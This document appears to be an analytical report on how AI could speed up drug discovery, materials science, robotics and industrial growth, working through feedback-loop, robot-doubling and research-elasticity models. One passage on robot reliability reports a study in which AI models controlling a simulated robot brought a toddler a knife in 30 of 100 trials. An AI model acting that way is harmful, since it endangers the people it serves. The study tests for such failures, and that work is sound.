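Genome design has advanced fastest where tests are quick. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA sequences, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This low success rate was enough because the designs were easy to test. The viruses have genomes of only about 5,000 letters and kill bacteria within hours. Testing 300 designs for a new crop or farm animal would be harder.

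### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Rentosertib has advanced further in development than any other drug for which AI found both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. According to *AI Meets IPF* (2025), an account by the trial's researchers, rentosertib was the first such drug to reach a clinical trial.

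The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China and gave them a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks (BiopharmaTrend, 2025). Patients who took the highest daily dose all at once could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the 95% confidence intervals were wide, from about 11 to 186 millilitres for that dose and from −116 to 76 for the placebo, and chance could just about explain the difference. The trial was mainly meant to test safety and was far too short to show whether patients live longer.

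Rentosertib also shows that testing a drug can take much longer than designing it. Insilico announced the molecule in early 2021, after about 18 months spent on the target and design. The trial results appeared in June 2025, and the company announced a phase III trial, the large test that normally precedes approval, only in 2026. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

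AI-designed drugs do well in phase I, which mainly tests safety in a small number of people. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives a 75% success rate for AI-enabled drugs at small and new companies, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. In phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works, the AI-enabled drugs did about as well as the others. Too few had reached phase III to compare. An earlier Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules, described in ProMarket, found success rates of 80% to 90% in phase I and about 40% in phase II.

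It is hard to say whether a 40% success rate is good. ProMarket calls it ordinary, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares it with an industry average of 29%. BioSpace also reports that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. If the 40% comes from four successes in those ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

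The phase I advantage may partly reflect a cautious choice of targets. Roland says that most of the AI-enabled drugs act on targets biologists already knew, which may make unpleasant surprises less likely. If the advantage is real, more drugs would succeed, but each would still spend just as long in trials. Suppose that 50% of ordinary drugs pass phase I, 40% of those pass phase II and 60% of those reach patients, so that 12 of every 100 drugs entering trials succeed. Raising the phase I rate to 75% would increase this to 18.

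Clinical development has not become faster. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that it took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. IQVIA (2026) attributes this to slow patient enrolment, longer trials and longer gaps between them. These figures are weak evidence about AI's effect so far, because most drugs that finished in 2025 entered trials long before today's AI existed. But they do show how little time better drug design can save by itself. According to BioSpace, Insilico takes 12 to 18 months to find a candidate drug, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. With another year for animal tests and ten for clinical development, a typical project would shrink from about 14 years to 12.

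### Self-driving laboratories and new materials

Chemists and materials scientists can automate much more of their testing, because a chemical reaction involves no human subjects and may finish within hours. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses that result to choose the next one. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had run 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the ones it started with.

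Biologists can also use such laboratories when their experiments fit into small wells on a plastic plate. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed tests of more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, reducing the cost of making the proteins by 40%. Both this project and the Liverpool one searched for a better version of a known recipe, and each experiment produced a number that the software could try to improve.

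Discovering something new is harder to automate. Google DeepMind's GNoME, a system that predicts which arrangements of atoms form stable crystals, proposed 2.2 million new crystals in 2023 and rated about 380,000 as stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of these, or about 0.2%. The same year, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to make 58 predicted compounds. Its builders reported that it made 41 of them in 17 days with almost no human help. At that pace, one laboratory would need more than 400 years to make all the crystals GNoME rated as stable.

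In 2024, the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that none of its products was a new material. The main error was overlooking disorder. A prediction might put two metals in separate, regular positions, while the real compound mixes them at random over the same positions. The two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the disordered version was often already known. Palgrave and Schoop estimated that this error affected about two-thirds of the claimed successes. Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built the A-Lab, defended it as a demonstration that a laboratory could make compounds autonomously. That defence is fair, but the A-Lab probably made no new materials.

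The same problem arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft system that designs materials with chosen properties. In 2025, its developers reported making one of its designs, a tantalum chromium oxide with a stiffness within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the disordered form of this compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. So automated laboratories can already make compounds quickly, but their automated analysis has not reliably identified what they made.

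Cost and safety also limit the spread of self-driving laboratories. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. He added that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Robots that handle real materials can also cause physical accidents that software alone cannot.

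### How much faster whole projects go

Saving time on individual tasks doesn't necessarily mean that scientists finish more projects. The best test so far comes from social science, where most of the work happens on a computer. In *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic picked 400 researchers at random and let them use Claude Code for free. Six months later, these researchers had begun 14% more empirical projects than those in a control group, but the number of papers they had submitted or posted was no higher.

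The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Six months is short for a social science paper, and free access increased AI use only modestly. For example, 42% of those given free access used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own did produce more research than those who hadn't, but this may be because more productive researchers were more likely to adopt them. Such self-selection may also explain much of the publication lead that Hao and colleagues found among scientists who use AI.

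No comparable trial seems to exist in a laboratory science, so the available estimates come from models. Anthropic's researchers combined the company's usage data with assumptions about which tasks AI can do. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), current AI could raise output by a factor of 1.96 in computer science and 1.41 in chemistry if every researcher adopted it. If AI did all the non-physical work, output would rise 15- or 16-fold in some computational fields but only three- or fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical tasks take up about 40% of researchers' time.

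Even the lower range may be optimistic. A chemist who now spends 40% of the week at the bench could do at most 2.5 times as much bench work by spending the whole week there. To get three or four times the output, laboratories would have to use the money they saved to hire more people for bench work, or learn more from each experiment. The model also leaves out some of the cost of equipment and materials. On the other hand, the model is based on people continuing to do the physical work, which better laboratory robots would change.

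### What flows back to AI

Some of AI's basic ideas came from biology. The first artificial neural networks, in the 1940s, were simplified models of nerve cells, and a later design for recognising images drew on studies of vision in cats. Today's language models came much more from better chips, more data and experiments on the models themselves. Neuroscience might yet lead to another important idea, but nothing suggests that faster drug discovery would bring it sooner.

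Materials science can advance AI more directly, through better chips. A better insulator or a better way to carry off heat would allow faster processors. Progress is slow because manufacturers have to fit a new material into a process with hundreds of steps and then show that it works in billions of transistors. Intel began using a hafnium-based insulator in 2007, roughly a decade after researchers began studying such materials for transistors. Even if AI had found the right compound immediately, most of that work would have remained.

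Laboratories that pay for AI also help to fund better AI, just as gamers once helped to fund better graphics processors. Drug companies have large research budgets, so this funding could become important if AI starts to bring them profitable drugs. For now, AI companies probably earn far more from programmers and office workers than from laboratories, and that demand would continue without any progress in biology.

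The strongest feedback loops are between laboratories and specialised AI models. AlphaFold was trained on experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, and researchers now use its predictions to solve more structures, which later models can be trained on. This loop is slow. After Hill and Stein removed duplicates, the archive had about 164,000 protein structures and was growing by about 8,500 a year, a rate at which it would take about 19 years to double. Self-driving laboratories could speed up the loop considerably in fields where a test takes minutes, as long as the results are correct and other researchers can use them. Cockburn and colleagues expected companies to compete for control of important datasets, which would keep some of the gains inside individual firms.

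This evidence suggests that AI mainly triggers advances in biology and chemistry, which have weak and slow effects on AI in return. AI researchers are among the heaviest users of AI tools. Park reports that specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2% of the Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's study, about 13 times their share, while chemists and medical researchers used Claude less than their numbers would suggest.

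## AI, robots and factories that build more of each other

New drugs give AI developers little in return, but better and more plentiful chips help them directly. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops that could speed up AI:

| Loop | What goes in | What comes out | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research labour and existing chips | Better training methods, data and ways of using a trained model | About three months |
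| Chip technology | AI research labour and physical experiments | Chips that do more calculations | Many months |
| Chip production | Robots, machinery, materials and power | More chip factories and more chips | Years |

The software loop takes about three months because developers need that long to train a leading model, although they can improve a finished model much faster. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but better chips matter little until there are many of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that manufacturers would need about a year to make as many new chips as already exist, based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled roughly every twelve months. New chip factories take years to build.

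The software loop needs only AI. In the chip technology loop, AI and chips accelerate each other. The chip production loop also involves robots, mining, construction and power, so it is much more likely than the software loop to produce a cluster of dissimilar technologies.

### When a loop gains speed

A feedback loop can run without accelerating. Davidson and colleagues ask whether doubling the research that goes into a loop more than doubles what comes out. Suppose that doubling the research brings *r* doublings in AI's efficiency, and that twice the efficiency lets developers run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes

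2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At 3.6, each takes 39% less time, and at 0.4, almost three times as long, so the loop soon dies out. They put the chance that the software loop can accelerate by itself at about 50%.

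Chips look more promising. Historically, doubling all the inputs to hardware research led to about five doublings in the calculations a dollar buys. The history of chip density fits this figure. Each doubling in density took about 15% more researchers than the last, so the number of researchers doubled after about five. Chips still improved at a steady pace, since better chips did not create more chip researchers. AI could change that by turning extra computing power into extra research labour. Davidson and colleagues give the chip technology loop a 65% chance of accelerating by itself. They acknowledge that doubling research labour alone should produce fewer than five doublings, because past budgets also paid for equipment and experiments.

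They are most confident about chip production, at 80%. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in the robots themselves would make the loop accelerate. All these percentages are very rough and leave out regulation and conflict.

How far each loop can go also matters. Davidson and colleagues measure this in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips. They think better software could raise effective compute about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. Better chips could raise it another millionfold, and making more chips could raise it another 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth.

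Different combinations of these loops would produce very different takeoffs. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until chip makers catch up, so AI arrives well before the robots. In another, the software and chip design loops are too weak to drive acceleration without more factories. AI, chips and robots then advance together, slowly at first, which looks much more like a cluster.

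### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar extended this reasoning from chips to everything factories make. They expect an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows rapidly because machines can build more machines with little human labour.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. An AI watching through a camera could tell an inexperienced mechanic which part to remove next, helping the mechanic work more like an expert. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the best manual workers produce two to six times as much as average ones. They also expect gains from better-run firms and from office workers moving into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones. Altogether, they think physical output might rise about tenfold.

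That seems too high. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the supply of new recruits is limited. Many manual workers also depend on machines that set the pace, such as stamping presses, and better instructions would not speed those machines up. But this stage could begin before anyone has built a good robot, because it needs only better AI and people willing to follow the AI's instructions.

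Robot factories take over in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar think that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, the number of robots would initially double in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. They estimated this partly by working out how long a dollar's worth of physical capital takes to produce a dollar's worth of new goods and services. American figures give a similar result. Around 2017, the country's businesses used roughly $34 trillion of equipment, buildings and infrastructure, and the economy produced about $19.5 trillion a year. If all that output could have gone into new capital, the stock would have grown by 57% a year and doubled in about 15 months, ignoring wear.

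The doubling time should then shorten as manufacturers gain experience. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production, though this varies by industry. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate doubles every three doublings, a thousandfold increase takes about four and a half years, and the last doubling takes six weeks. The same increase takes two years if the growth rate doubles with every doubling, and nearly six years if it doubles every five. The learning rate therefore matters about as much as the starting speed.

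The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that build things almost atom by atom. Smaller objects are generally quicker to build, partly because they have more surface area for their size and so can take in material faster. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit fly populations can double within days, and rat populations in about six weeks. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

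This stage is the most speculative. Fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made and build only more flies, whereas machines would have to start from ore and sunlight and eventually produce everything in a modern economy. But organisms did not evolve to build factories, so the speed at which they reproduce need not be a limit for machines.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the software explosion because AI can learn thinking tasks more easily than physical ones. AI companies can observe their own programmers and test a program in seconds, whereas a robot has to practise on real objects or in an imperfect simulation. Davidson and Hadshar also expect the industrial explosion to run more slowly, for two reasons. AI chips double their calculations per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robots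 may take one to four years. Copying a factory also takes months or years, compared with minutes for a finished program.

### How long robots take to double

The cost of a robot includes much more than the work of putting it together. Let *c* be the number of robot-hours it takes to make one robot along with its share of new factories, mines and power stations. Let *h* be the hours a robot works each year and *L* its life in years. If robots do nothing except build more robots, their number grows at the rate

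*g* = *h*/*c* − 1/*L*

and doubles every (ln 2)/*g* years.

Suppose building a robot takes 8,000 robot-hours: 500 for assembly, 2,500 for parts and materials, and 5,000 for the robot's share of new factories, mines and power stations. If each robot works 8,000 hours a year and lasts five years, the annual growth rate *g* is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the number of robots doubles in about ten months. Halving the total to 4,000 hours raises *g* to 1.8 and cuts the doubling time to under five months. Halving only the assembly time would shorten the doubling time by less than two weeks.

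This simple version assumes that new robots start work immediately. If each one enters service half a year after the labour that went into it, the equation becomes

*g* = (*h*/*c*)*e*^(−*g*/2) − 1/*L*.

| Cost of one robot | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 robot-hours | 10 months | 15 months |
| 4,000 robot-hours | 5 months | 8 months |
| 2,000 robot-hours | 2 months | 5 months |

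Cutting the cost of robots to a quarter makes them double almost five times as fast if there is no delay in building factories, but only about three times as fast with the delay. As robots get cheaper, further cost cuts speed up doubling less and less unless factories also become quicker to build.

The same reasoning explains why a robot can pay for itself long before the economy could double. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the researcher Damon Binder considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. It would earn back its price in about six weeks. But he estimates that the economy would take about a year to double, because doubling it mostly requires more buildings and machinery, not more robots.

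### Supply chains, mines, power and permits

Binder based this estimate on US government tables that record what 398 industries buy from one another and on figures for how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. He then used a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest growth the whole system could sustain if people reinvested everything it produced.

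The table shows what happens as Binder adds obstacles. It assumes that factories run around the clock, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance.

| What the estimate includes | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
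| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Consumption slows growth more than any other item in the table. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row rises only to about 18 months. All these estimates hold technology fixed apart from the automation itself, so better methods could make growth faster.

*Wear* has a small effect because the estimate already includes it. Machines might wear out faster if they ran day and night, but if wear rose in proportion to output, the wartime growth rate would fall by only about 2.5 percentage points.

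*Mining* would get harder as companies used up the best deposits. Doubling the economy would mean digging up about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. The average mined copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper, and Binder estimates that the marginal grade would fall to about 0.37%. But he argues that mining is a small part of the economy, and that aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. In his model, making metals and other minerals harder to mine reduces growth by only about 0.02 a year.

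*Energy* is a more serious obstacle. Binder calculates that quadrupling the economy with current methods would largely exhaust the world's oil. Switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, even at the prices he expects in 2030, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 17. He agrees with a reader that the four hours of battery storage in the solar case are not enough. Solar growth also has a physical limit, because a panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. If panels were the only source of energy, and all of it went into making more panels, they could not double much faster than every eight months. Better panels or other sources of power would relax this limit.

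Binder's model is less convincing on supply chains because it treats each industry as a single pool of goods, which may hide a shortage of one essential part. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips could be a bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy would need, and that the industry could expand to make up for long delivery times. He also accepted that his figures might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector. His answer seems too quick, because a chip factory without the right printing machines can't produce any advanced chips, however little those machines cost compared with the rest of the economy.

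Robot production has a similar bottleneck in reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement. Each humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world makes about three million of one important type a year. A humanoid needs six of that type, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if humanoid makers buy the entire supply. The limit can rise, because reducers are much easier to make than chips and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030.

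Permits and other rules could add years. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while comparable projects outside China usually take two years or more. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if one country keeps the robots out, another will build them and become far richer. He also defends an estimate of roughly annual doubling, even under heavy regulation, in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* Such competition makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but a country without advanced chips or reducers can't simply take over from one that regulates.

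Some tasks may also still need people. Binder argues that if humans had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because those freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining ones. This works only if people can learn the remaining tasks, and twenty cleaners can't quickly replace one specialist in chip-making equipment.

An automated economy would also have to start from the one that exists now, which mostly makes consumer goods and services. The fastest-growing version of Binder's model economy devotes 17% of its output to machinery, compared with 1% today. When he modelled the transition, overall production took several years to double. Electricity generation took about four years to double, then two years to double again. He calls a few years' delay a rounding error, given how uncertain the arrival date of human-level AI is. That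 may be fair when predicting whether an industrial explosion will happen, but a delay of a few years could easily determine whether AI and robots arrive together.

The economists Trammell and Korinek think fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth, even if people still did the research. They are less sure that automating research alone would do so. If they are right, robots matter more to the speed of takeoff, measured by its effect on the economy, than the focus on software suggests.

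### Robots at the end of 2026

Robots are improving quickly, in large part because of AI built for other purposes. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this kind. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the model succeeded 30% to 100% more often than an earlier system, depending on the type of task, and worked 20% to 30% faster.

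Google DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model tracked the job's progress while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or whether it kept up with the line. If 96% is the success rate for each bracket, a set of ten would be completely right only about two-thirds of the time, so a factory would need people to check the robot's work.

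General-purpose language models can now do some of this work without special training in robotics. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written. This first version is a research preview, and it tests whether a model can learn from a little practice as well as control a robot.

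How well a language model controls a robot depends on how people connect the two. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to move each joint, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. A language model may therefore be good at supervising a robot well before it can replace the software that keeps the robot upright.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) covers a wider range of tests. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground also reports that capability rose more than ninefold in those three months, but it measures capability as the odds of beating an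 older model called π0. Those odds rose from about 11 to 1 to 104 to 1, which means winning 99% of the time instead of 92%. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

These results weaken one reason for expecting robots to lag far behind AI. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues called robotics a relatively slow area of AI. If language models can supply much of the intelligence that robots lacked, better AI improves robots almost immediately, and the remaining delay comes mainly from hardware and reliability.

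Robots may take a while to become reliable. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only described what they would do, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. One of them brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so such mistakes should be rarer in ordinary use. The paper also describes a long history of premature forecasts. In 1983, an analyst put the real market for personal robots ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every household by 2020.

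The number of capable robots is still tiny. These are Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2025:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid figure is a poor guide to long-run growth, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Robot prices vary widely. Basic four-legged robots cost about $1,600, and Unitree sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for about $13,500. Binder puts full-size humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Tesla is aiming for $20,000.

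Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A robot working around the clock puts in the hours of about four people, so ten million would replace at most 40 million workers, or about 1% of the world's workforce. Denain and Rivière assume that people still run the factories, so robots that helped build robots could speed up production after the first few waves.

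AI is triggering advances in robotics, but the two don't yet form a loop. Although chip factories already use plenty of conventional automation, humanoid robots contribute almost nothing to making chips, so *p*, the help that robots give to AI in the toy model of AI and robotics, is still close to zero.

### Who gets the chips and the power

Even without robots, AI companies already speed up chip production, because their orders give chip makers a reason to build factories and develop better processes. Other industries can later use some of those factories and processes. But new factories take years to build, and until they open, AI companies' purchases can leave fewer chips for other buyers.

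Suppose AI uses 20 of every 100 units of a scarce component, leaving 80 for other buyers. If AI's demand doubles each year while total supply grows by 10%, AI will take 80 of 121 units after two years, and other buyers will get 41, about half of what they had. If supply instead doubled over those two years, they would get 120.

Memory chips are a clear case of such a squeeze, and a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests them as a preview of what rapid growth would bring. In December 2025, the American manufacturer Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply data centres instead. Makers of phones, cars and robots need memory too, so a robot company that gets better software from the AI boom may also have to pay more for its parts.

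Electricity is less scarce worldwide but can be very scarce locally. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, which would still leave about 97% for other users. But data centres are concentrated in a few regions. In the largest American electricity market, which includes northern Virginia, the price that power stations receive for promising to be available rose more than ninefold between the auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26, partly because of expected demand from data centres. A factory or laboratory in such a region may pay more for electricity and wait longer for a connection.

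The same demand can help other energy technologies. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from a reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor's owner had shut it down in 2019 and planned to restart it to supply Microsoft. Google agreed to buy power from several small reactors of a new design. These contracts give nuclear companies customers willing to pay for reliable power. If the new design works, other customers will be able to buy it too.

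An industrial explosion would make competition much more intense. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first and even more people might take factory jobs. A firm with a new medicine or a new kind of aircraft would have to compete for the same builders and machine tools. AI might help the firm finish a design years earlier but also lengthen its wait for a factory.

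## How much faster research could go when experiments stay slow

Even without robots, AI could speed up technological progress by doing the work of researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this would probably cause a technology explosion, a large and sustained rise in the rate of progress across many fields. They expect a century of progress in less than ten years.

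Their argument starts from the fact that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of thinking AI can do grows about 25-fold. AI grows this fast because the computing power AI companies have to run it increases 2.5-fold each year, and each unit of that power does about ten times as much work of a given quality as it did the year before. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does little of the world's research. But once AI does as much research thinking as all human researchers together, total research effort starts to grow almost as fast as AI does.

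### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics. If *A* is the level of technology and *S* is research effort, technology grows at the rate

*g* = *αS*^*λ*/*A*^*β*,

where *α* is a constant, and *λ* and *β* represent two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. With *λ* at 0.75, a hundredfold rise in effort speeds up progress only about 32-fold. Researchers also tend to find the easiest ideas first, which economists call fishing out. With *β* at 2.4, doubling the level of technology leaves the same effort producing only about a fifth as much growth. Both values come from Bloom and colleagues.

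In the long run, technology in this equation grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year, which makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive after a century. To make the same progress in a decade, technology would have to grow ten times as fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate the research effort needed in two steps. Effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to make progress ten times as fast. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, it then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, over ten years. Multiplying the two factors gives about 620, which they report as "600 or more".

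This estimate is somewhat too low. A century of 4% growth multiplies research effort by about 50, not 29, and the faster decade has to include all of that growth, so the total increase should be about 1,100-fold. If effort rises at a steady rate, with no jump at the start, the equation requires a 2,700-fold increase.

Even a factor of 2,700 is tiny next to the growth forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In the paper's conservative scenario, a shortage of electricity stops companies from using more computing power to train AI, and AI doesn't set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI doubles, so research effort rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The paper puts the result at more than 300 years of progress. Solving the equation gives about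 280, which hardly changes the conclusion.

The conclusion depends more on how much researchers get in one another's way. A footnote describes a variant, credited to the economist Phil Trammell, in which progress rises with the *logarithm* of research effort. This would make sense if AI researchers soon ran out of work they could do in parallel and had to wait for each other's results. A ten-million-fold rise in effort would then make technology grow by about 20% a year, or 13 times today's rate, but only if ideas never got harder to find. If they got harder to find as assumed earlier, the decade would bring fewer than 40 years of progress.

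### Adding experiments that stay slow

The equation also treats research as if it consisted only of thinking. Suppose instead that research needs both thinking, *T*, and experiments, *E*, with equal weights, and that both are 1 today. A common formula for combining them is

*S* = (½*T*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of thinking to experiments by *σ*%. If *σ* is zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

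When the elasticity *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *S* = √(*TE*). A thousandfold increase in thinking with no more experiments then multiplies research effort by about 32, and more thinking always helps. When *σ* is below 1 and the number of experiments stays fixed, research effort can never exceed 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) times its current level, however much thinking AI does.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes *S* = 1/(½/*T* + ½/*E*), which describes a project with two steps that take equally long, one after the other. If a chemist spends a year designing a molecule and a year testing it, instant design cuts the project from two years to one, and only faster tests could shorten it further.

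The last column below shows the result of putting this formula into the earlier equation for technological progress. It assumes that thinking rises ten-million-fold over a decade, as in the conservative scenario, while experiments stay fixed.

| Elasticity | Research effort after a 1,000-fold rise in thinking | Highest possible | Progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 330 times | No limit | 250 years |
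| 1 | 32 times | No limit | 103 years |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times | 31 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 13 years |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 10 years |

The forecast therefore depends much more on the elasticity than on how fast AI grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ten-million-fold rise adds only three years of progress to the decade's usual ten.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments, but they assume that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is exactly 1. They give thinking a weight of 70%, based on labour's share of research spending, and conclude that a century of progress in a decade would require a 10,000-fold rise in thinking instead of about 1,000-fold. Their conservative scenario easily exceeds that. But with the same weights and an elasticity below about 0.82, even unlimited thinking from the first day would not produce that much progress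 in ten years.

The same assumption appears in work on computer chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate that doubling the thinking alone would double chip performance three times instead of five, because thinking is perhaps 60% of the inputs to chip research. This correction is right if the elasticity is 1. If it is lower, the benefit of extra thinking shrinks further as thinking becomes plentiful.

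### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones expects low elasticities to hold back AI's effect on growth for decades. He calls the tasks that limit everything else weak links. His standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though nearly everything else worked.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an elasticity of 0.3 between the tasks in the American economy. Most estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating whole tasks.

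The history of computers also suggests that computing does not easily replace other inputs. Chips have tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing were an easy substitute, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones making the same point about desktop computers, which are about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s but have not made people anything like 100 million times as productive.

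Thinking work that a person could do at a computer makes up about a third of the economy. Unlimited automation of all of it would raise output by less than a fifth if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, but would more than triple output if it is 0.75.

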